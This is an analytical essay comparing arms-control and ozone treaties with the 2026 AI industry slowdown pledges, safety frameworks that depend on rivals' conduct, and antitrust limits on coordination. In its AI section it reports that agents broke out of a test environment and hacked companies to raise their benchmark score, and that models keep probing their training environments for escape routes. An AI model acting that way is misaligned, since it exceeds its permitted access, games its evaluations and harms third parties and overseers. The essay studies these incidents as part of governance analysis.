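A faction that rejects a peace agreement has to keep fighting for its refusal to have any effect, but a government that rejects a treaty on a technology only has to carry on as before, and it may pick up the business that members give up. Civil wars therefore offer little guidance on treaty holdouts, but three treaties have faced both holdouts and members who cheated. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons outright. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks to all three for precedents for an AI agreement.

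### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used to be common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. When they escape, they drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Because they do the same damage wherever they escape, a country that kept making them would still have gotten most of the benefit if every other country stopped.

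No higher authority can force a state to join a treaty or keep to it. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked when an agreement can be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. His two mathematical models suggested that such agreements often achieve little more than countries would have achieved without them.

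Suppose 100 similar countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all of them cut, each gains 300 and pays 10. But a country that stops cutting saves 10 and loses only 3, so it comes out 7 ahead. A treaty could hold with at most four of the 100 countries. If one of the four left, the other three would each be paying 10 for a gain of 9, so they would stop cutting too. With five members, one could leave and still benefit from the other four's cuts, because those four would carry on.

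Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.2 for each member it can't trade with. When the treaty has four members, an outsider loses 0.8, which is less than the 7 it saves, so it still does better by staying out. When the treaty has 36 members, an outsider loses 7.2, so it should join. If a fund also covers half of a poorer country's cost of 10, staying out saves that country only 2, so it should join once there are 11 members, when staying out would lose it 2.2.

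Early members therefore matter a great deal. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, showed that tying trade to a global public good at best creates a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what the others choose. In the example without the fund, a treaty with 30 members would shrink, while one with 40 would attract every other country.

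The Montreal Protocol used both a trade ban and a fund. Its members agreed not to trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals or in products containing them. They also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, but dropped the idea when experts called it impracticable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers the trade ban the main incentive to join and comply, although members never had to impose it. Threats like this often fail because carrying them out hurts the side that makes them, but members stood to gain from this ban because CFC production could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. The protocol also reduced this risk by limiting each member's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production.

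Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. A country that exceeded its cap was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But it could refuse to join the next period unless it got a generous cap, so in practice it decided its own punishment. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above its target.

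The fund dates from 1990. Rich countries agreed to pay poorer ones' extra costs of complying, and by July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion. Poorer countries also had a grace period before their limits began, but they had to reach the same end point as everyone else. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members agreed on $695 million for the fund over 2027 to 2029, a little under half of it carried over from earlier years.

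India shows how the ban and the fund worked together. It planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. But its potential export market shrank as more countries signed, and the fund offered to help pay for the phase-out. India joined in 1992, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts. In Stedman's terms, the treaty used both inducement and coercion on a holdout with a limited aim. India wanted cheap refrigeration and a chemical industry and had no interest in wrecking the treaty.

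The treaty also had an easier problem to solve than climate change. Barrett points out that ozone loss harms every country, that replacing the chemicals cost little, and that the companies that made them were best placed to sell the substitutes. Some economists even argued that the protocol merely wrote down what countries would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did have an effect. India's change of course also suggests that it did, although one country's decision can't settle the argument.

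### CFC-11: cheating inside a member state

Every state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so it has no outside spoilers left. Its most serious known breach came from factories inside a member state.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. After that, its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year as the gas left in old foam and cooling equipment leaked away. From about 2013 it fell more slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions had risen and that somebody was probably making the gas again.

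They worked this out from air samples. Two independent networks measure CFC-11 at a total of 13 remote sites. Scientists know roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas, so they can calculate how much new gas must be entering it. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases in the autumn air, a sign of emissions from eastern Asia.

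Finding the factories required measurements closer to them. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used wind data to trace polluted air from two monitoring stations in the region back to its origin. It attributed much of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 along with it. Emissions of both chemicals from eastern China changed in step with those of CFC-11, which faster leaks from old foam would not explain.

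NOAA (2021) published these estimates:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (thousand metric tons a year) | Eastern China (thousand metric tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise and about 60 percent of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest, because the monitoring stations don't cover enough of the world.

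According to idw, a German science news service, Chinese officials told the treaty's members that inspectors had found banned chemicals at factories, and that arrests, seizures and plant demolitions had followed. A chemical trader in Shandong told The New York Times (2021) that CFC-11 hadn't disappeared but was "much scarcer than before". Emissions had fallen back to their earlier level before the pandemic closed any factories. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that if emissions stay down, the illegal production will add less than 2.5 percent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere. They can't say exactly how much CFC-11 the factories made, because much of it is still inside foam and will leak out for years.

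This looks like firms cheating inside a state that meant to comply. China's government had little to gain from slightly cheaper foam, and it acted soon after scientists exposed the problem. But its inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the air samples implied, so local officials may have protected some producers. Atmospheric measurements can't show who knew about the cheating, but they let outsiders watch the emissions fall. China could therefore prove that it had acted, which the moderates in Kydd and Walter's model could not do.

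Detection still took about five years, and it depended on scientific networks that the treaty's members don't fully control or pay for. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their meeting in Kigali that November, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on terms for the host countries.

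Members also don't always act on what they detect. Measurements of the air suggest that emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty now controls, are far higher than governments report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) put the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 metric tons. A year later members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily. It is harder to tell whether anyone is cheating on carbon tetrachloride, because factories may still legally use it as a raw material. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region released about 7,600 metric tons a year, more than a decade after members had phased out the uses that let it escape.

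### The states that never joined the nuclear treaty

The NPT, unlike the Montreal Protocol, gives its members permanently different rights. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members agree not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

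India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, probably had them before the treaty opened for signature. India objected that the treaty protected the existing nuclear powers, and in 1974 it tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998, just over two weeks after India resumed testing.

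Members controlled reactors, uranium and fuel technology that holdouts wanted. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 agreed to stop most nuclear sales to states that don't accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. The restrictions held back India's civilian nuclear power industry but didn't stop its weapons program, because India had its own scientists, some domestic uranium, and spent fuel from existing reactors. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule, even though India kept its weapons. The United States had pushed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner, which illustrates how a threat to withhold trade weakens when a powerful member wants good relations with the holdout.

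By the definition used here, India and Israel are non-parties rather than spoilers, because they refused the terms openly and did not try to undo other countries' restraint. Pakistan, also outside the NPT, is harder to classify. A. Q. Khan, who had led its uranium enrichment program, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea while they were members, which helped them cheat. How much the Pakistani government knew is still disputed.

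One holdout, South Africa, did give up its weapons. It built six nuclear bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them as the Cold War and its own war in Angola were ending, and joined the treaty in 1991. Years of sanctions had put pressure on the country, but they were mainly a response to apartheid, so it's difficult to give the treaty much credit for the disarmament.

### North Korea: a member that cheated and left

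North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated plutonium, which it could use in a bomb, more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to examine two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect.

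In 1994 North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing the site. After former president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea, the two governments agreed in October on a freeze. North Korea would shut down its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring, and an international group led by the United States would supply fuel oil and build it two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

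The freeze lasted eight years. North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon in that time, and two larger reactors that could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year were never finished. But it was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that only one day of its 1993 withdrawal notice remained. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and five more by September 2017.

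Inducements therefore delayed North Korea's nuclear program and limited the size of its arsenal, but did not end the program. Critics of the 1994 deal say that North Korea took the payments and cheated, as a greedy spoiler would. Defenders reply that the other side delivered late. The new reactors were supposed to start operating around 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. North Korea would have had reason to keep a second program in reserve whether it feared attack or had always intended to have the bomb.

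Coercion achieved less. The threats of 1994 probably helped to bring about the freeze, but they came with an offer. From 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that eventually covered most of North Korea's exports, and five of the country's six nuclear tests came after the sanctions began. China, its main trading partner, voted for the sanctions but enforced them unevenly because it did not want the regime to collapse. Military force was unattractive because North Korean artillery can reach Seoul. Members could make North Korea poorer, but its leaders preferred that to giving up the bomb.

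The NPT survived all this. In 1995, two years after North Korea first threatened to leave, members extended the treaty indefinitely. Many of them still refuse to accept North Korea's 2003 withdrawal as legitimate, and no other state has used the withdrawal clause, as Finke reports. South Korea and Japan, the neighbors with the most to fear, could probably have built their own weapons but relied on American promises to defend them. A North Korean bomb didn't change most other members' reasons for not wanting one. The holdouts did no new damage to trust because everybody knew about them from the start, as with the excluded rebel groups that Nilsson studied.

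In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, but alliances, cost and the difficulty of building a bomb also held countries back, and nobody can separate these effects cleanly. Fear of nuclear war also helped. Finke argues that governments accepted unusually intrusive inspections because they believed the danger was real and intolerable.

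### The secret Soviet germ weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders expanded their germ weapons program just as they were joining the convention. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization and ran a network of laboratories and factories. At its height the whole program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive program in 1969, but a treaty without inspections gave it no way to prove that. Fear may therefore have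 driven some of the Soviet cheating, even though it looks like an attempt to gain an advantage while others disarmed.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but it couldn't send anyone to investigate, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson settled the matter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They mapped where the victims had been during the day and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

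Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad that was part of the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that the program was much larger than Western intelligence had thought. The British and American governments didn't publish what he said. They raised it privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cooperation they needed on nuclear arms and the future of Germany. British and American experts visited in 1991 but met with denials and obstruction.

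In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had violated the convention and ordered it ended. By then the Soviet Union and Russia had been in breach for about 17 years. Alibek moved to the United States that year and supplied much of the detail about the program. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. The US government still accuses Russia of violations, and Russia accuses the United States of running illegal laboratories in Ukraine. The convention provides no reliable way to test either accusation.

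Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the commercial secrets of honest companies. The objection had some merit, because the same equipment can grow vaccines or weapons, and a laboratory can destroy a small stock of germs quickly. But the Soviet program was enormous, and even imperfect inspections would have made it harder to hide.

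### Visibility, leverage and harm

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, the NPT about 190 and the Biological Weapons Convention 189. Membership is therefore a very poor guide to whether a treaty works. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but a government that can cheat undetected has no reason to leave.

| Treaty | Could others see cheating? | Did outsiders need something members controlled? | How much harm could one violator do? |
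|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, though it took years | Yes: trade and money to replace the chemicals | A modest delay in the ozone layer's recovery |
| NPT | Partly | Partly: civilian nuclear technology and trade | A new nuclear threat, mainly to its region |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly at all | Very little | Potentially mass death, if it used the weapons |

CFC-11 emissions could be detected because the gas escaped into air that anyone could sample. Nuclear programs leave traces too, but someone has to get close enough to find them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons program partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. They had been checking the material that Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA approved a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A biological weapons laboratory may release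 nothing unless it has an accident, and whether an accident had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was disputed for more than a decade.

Detecting a violation helps only if someone can then change the violator's mind. China wanted to remain in good standing and could close the factories without giving up anything it valued. North Korea wanted the bomb more than anything members could offer or take away, so its case became a stalemate even though everyone knew the facts. The balance of need between members and outsiders also changes. India once needed nuclear trade with NPT members, but the members later decided that they wanted India as a partner.

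The ozone and nuclear treaties also left time to respond to violations. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production did limited damage because ozone loss builds up slowly, and a decade passed between North Korea's first announcement that it would leave and its departure. Other countries had no such chance to respond to the Soviet biological weapons program, since nobody outside knew its size until 1989. Its weapons could have killed enormous numbers of people, and the convention did nothing to stop them. Soviet leaders never ordered a large-scale attack with them, probably because of nuclear deterrence, the risk to their own population and their own caution. The convention survived partly because these other restraints did much to prevent the weapons from being used.

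## The American AI companies' slowdown pledges of 2026

Members of the ozone and weapons treaties at least knew what they had agreed not to do. The leading American AI companies publicly agreed for much of 2026 that the industry should slow down, but a company can be an inside spoiler only if it has made a promise specific enough to break.

### From the July letter to the November essays

On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios reported. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies,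 including the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared a week later, on July 28, with 1,134 signatures, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, added a comment saying he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

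Meanwhile, OpenAI paused some of its own work. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

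In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now study misbehavior in real systems. When others called for a pause in 2023, the models were too weak to learn much from.

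Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied in agreement the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on September 29 he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei published his second essay in November. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

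### What the companies promised

The July letter did not commit its signatories to slowing down. Employees signed as individuals, and their one request was to the US government. The replies to Amodei's first essay also expressed support without making promises. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but he did not accept a limit on how fast OpenAI could develop AI.

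*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the accord's declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord calls for internal controls to track dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and to keep models from hacking other systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Mascellino, they accepted that laws might eventually make sense but committed to these measures regardless.

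Deutscher points out that several of the measures already existed at the companies. The accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Each auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board, so rivals might not hear about a failed audit. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce the commitments.

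| Text | What it commits companies to | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Anthropic alone: employee-like access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | The evaluators can report it |
| White House accord, September | Six companies: internal controls, audits and board oversight | An outside auditor and the company's board | No announced penalty |
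| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic alone: voluntary first steps toward a proposed law | Mainly the evaluators, for now | No legal penalty unless Congress passes the law |

The law that Amodei proposed in November would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. Anthropic has taken steps that it hopes to "formalize over time", so it can still change them.

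California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, gives some company promises legal force. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The companies' actions since then have varied. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI resumed training in an environment with no live internet access, where its strongest models keep looking for ways out, as it explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and *Managing frontier AI risk*. It can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the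 safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company also brought in embedded evaluators in November. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord but do not appear to have announced anything comparable.

OpenAI is the only leading company in this account that actually paused. Its pauses were unilateral and short, and they followed failures in its own security, so they don't show that it would wait for anyone else. They suggest that a company can pause briefly without serious commercial harm. On September 29, two days before the September pause ended, OpenAI presented a large set of new products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Basu.

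### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Each leading developer has a written framework that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the developer promises stronger protection against theft and misuse. Three of these frameworks also account for the possibility that a rival won't adopt similar safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share evidence that they are. Axios reported in August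 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so this wording may not last.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopt them. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it states no test for when the company may hold back.

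Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the strictest of the three. In it, the company promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Later versions added a footnote allowing it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to stop. The new version separates what the company will do alone, such as publishing regular reports on risk, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still says it will delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

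The companies have serious reasons for these clauses. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, strict safeguards on another model prevent few attacks and mostly inconvenience honest users. A developer that stops alone also loses money, staff and the chance to study the most capable models. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the highest security standards without government help, and that it had been wrong to expect regulation soon after its original policy.

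Conditional promises can hold an agreement together. In Barrett's models of environmental treaties, a country stays in partly because the others would stop cutting emissions if it left. But this threat works only on a party that wants the others to keep their commitments. A developer that wants customers, or that publishes open-weight models on principle, may not care whether its rivals keep their safeguards.

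### How one defection could spread

Suppose companies A, B and C put strict safeguards on models that are good at hacking. Company D, which never joined them, releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

A has a framework like OpenAI's. It confirms what D has done, concludes that its own safeguards no longer prevent much harm, and announces that it will loosen them. It then loosens them until they are only a little stricter than D's. B has a framework like Google DeepMind's. It adopted its most expensive protections on the understanding that the rest of the industry would do the same, and it drops them because two of its three competitors have not. C has a policy like Anthropic's and had been delaying a new model because it led the field and thought the danger was significant. Now that A and B are moving faster, C no longer leads, so it no longer meets its policy's condition for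 waiting.

Nobody in this example has broken a promise, because D made none and the other three followed their own published rules. If D then weakens its safeguards further, A can weaken its own again, because A's promise to stay stricter than D requires less of A as D's safeguards weaken.

The argument that one more relaxed developer adds little risk is fairly strong for misuse, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model and D has already supplied it. The argument is much weaker for accidents in which a developer loses control of its own model, because every developer can have one. Suppose each of the four has a 1 percent chance of a serious escape in a year if it is careful and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. The chance of at least one escape is then 3.9 percent if all four are careful, 7.8 percent if only D is careless, and 18.5 percent if all four are careless. Even C, the last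 to relax, adds 3.4 percentage points, nearly as much as D did.

The figures are invented and treat the accidents as independent, but they show where a rival-dependent clause makes sense. A company could reasonably relax a filter that stops users from asking about explosives once the answers are available everywhere. It has much less reason to relax containment during training just because a rival has done so. OpenAI's clause covers every risk category its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself. However, the requirement not to increase overall risk should rule out the worst cases if the company applies it honestly.

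Anthropic's rewrite comes closest to a real example of the pattern. Anthropic had made a strict promise, saw competitors moving ahead without one, and replaced it with a conditional promise seven months before its chief executive asked the industry to slow down together. Inside spoilers typically act in secret, and Anthropic announced the change, but rivals who had relied on the original promise would still have been wrong to do so.

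### The pressures to defect

The two companies that have said the most about slowing down also have investors to satisfy. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's first day of trading, November 19, valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. That price reflects an expectation of rapid growth for years, and a long slowdown would disappoint the investors who paid it.

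Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This removes one source of pressure, but private investors expect growth too. Stock market investors could also oppose an industry-wide slowdown, because roughly 40 percent of the US market's value is tied to expectations about AI, as Axios reported in July.

Listing on a stock exchange makes it riskier for a company to falsely claim that it is following a safety commitment, because investors can sue a public company that misleads them about something important. But a company that honestly announces it is abandoning the commitment doesn't face that risk, and its shareholders might welcome the decision.

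A competitor's release creates a more immediate problem, because customers can switch to a better coding agent within days, while the benefit of caution is invisible and spread over everyone. Executives may respond by shortening safety work without deciding to abandon it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders called for faster model testing and that staff warnings about cybersecurity went unheeded months before the Hugging Face hack. Stedman's question about leaders and followers is relevant because a chief executive can sincerely support pacing in public while managers under deadline cut the time that pacing requires.

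### Why competitors can't simply agree

American law makes a detailed slowdown agreement risky even for companies that want one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds "per se", without hearing the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is in form an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

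A safety justification might not protect a slowdown agreement under antitrust law, even if a court weighed the agreement's benefits. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

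The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them resume after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
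- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still restrict another's output.
- If the companies sign a formal pact with one another, they risk per se illegality.

A promise to pause, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would make a slowdown last, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists. This helps explain why Amodei's first step was unilateral and why the accord's signers described safety as each company's own responsibility.

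In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one to begin. On September 18, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that the essay and the replies to it amounted to an illegal agreement. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down alone or lobby for regulation, but object to "collective restraint". They have to show that statements of support amounted to an agreement, which looks difficult because none of them specified a speed, and a real pacing agreement would be easier to challenge.

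The companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, giving his personal view, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption.

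Less sweeping options exist. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests that they use new guidelines to explain when a court should weigh a pause's benefits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether companies need such guidance or existing law already leaves room for genuine safety cooperation. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at a given capability, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, though he saw no sign that Congress was about to act.

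### Capture, or too little control

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Large developers can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a limit on speed protects whoever is ahead. Amodei gave the critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some people who want more control over the industry are also suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

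Parts of the November plan don't fit this charge well. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed the rules. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite of both. The plan could still favor Anthropic, and lawmakers could guard against that by exempting small developers and keeping the companies out of decisions about when a rival may train. The antitrust exemption is harder to defend, because private talks about pace could easily become talks about products.

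The writer David Karpf has raised the separate question of who should set the pace. Even a sincere and well-informed chief executive has no mandate to decide how quickly everyone else's work and security should change. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, but the companies still choose which dangers to measure, what thresholds to set and when to judge that the danger has passed. Trump said the companies should police themselves, which leaves those choices with them.

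Others doubt that voluntary pledges can hold at all. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, asked developers in 2023 to pause their largest training runs for six months, and Felstead observes that none did. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks. Mowshowitz objects instead to Anthropic's hope of leading a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. He says Anthropic also has to race toward superintelligence to lead, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate.

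A day after the accord, Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. An investigation can uncover false statements to the public, but it can't hold the companies to a pace they never agreed to.

### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei proposes to address doubts about voluntary pledges by embedding outside evaluators in the companies. An ordinary evaluator tests a finished model shortly before release and sees what the developer provides. An embedded evaluator could also examine how the company trains its models, whether it follows its own safety rules and whether it has reported its accidents. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

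Such access would make the most likely kinds of cheating harder. A company could call a major training run a routine update in a public report, but it would have more trouble fooling someone who could see the run and talk to the people working on it. Evaluators could also clear an honest company of suspicion. In Kydd and Walter's model, trust collapses because one side can't tell whether the other tried to prevent an attack. A rival that hears rumors of a secret model has the same problem, and an independent report could resolve it without revealing trade secrets to the rival.

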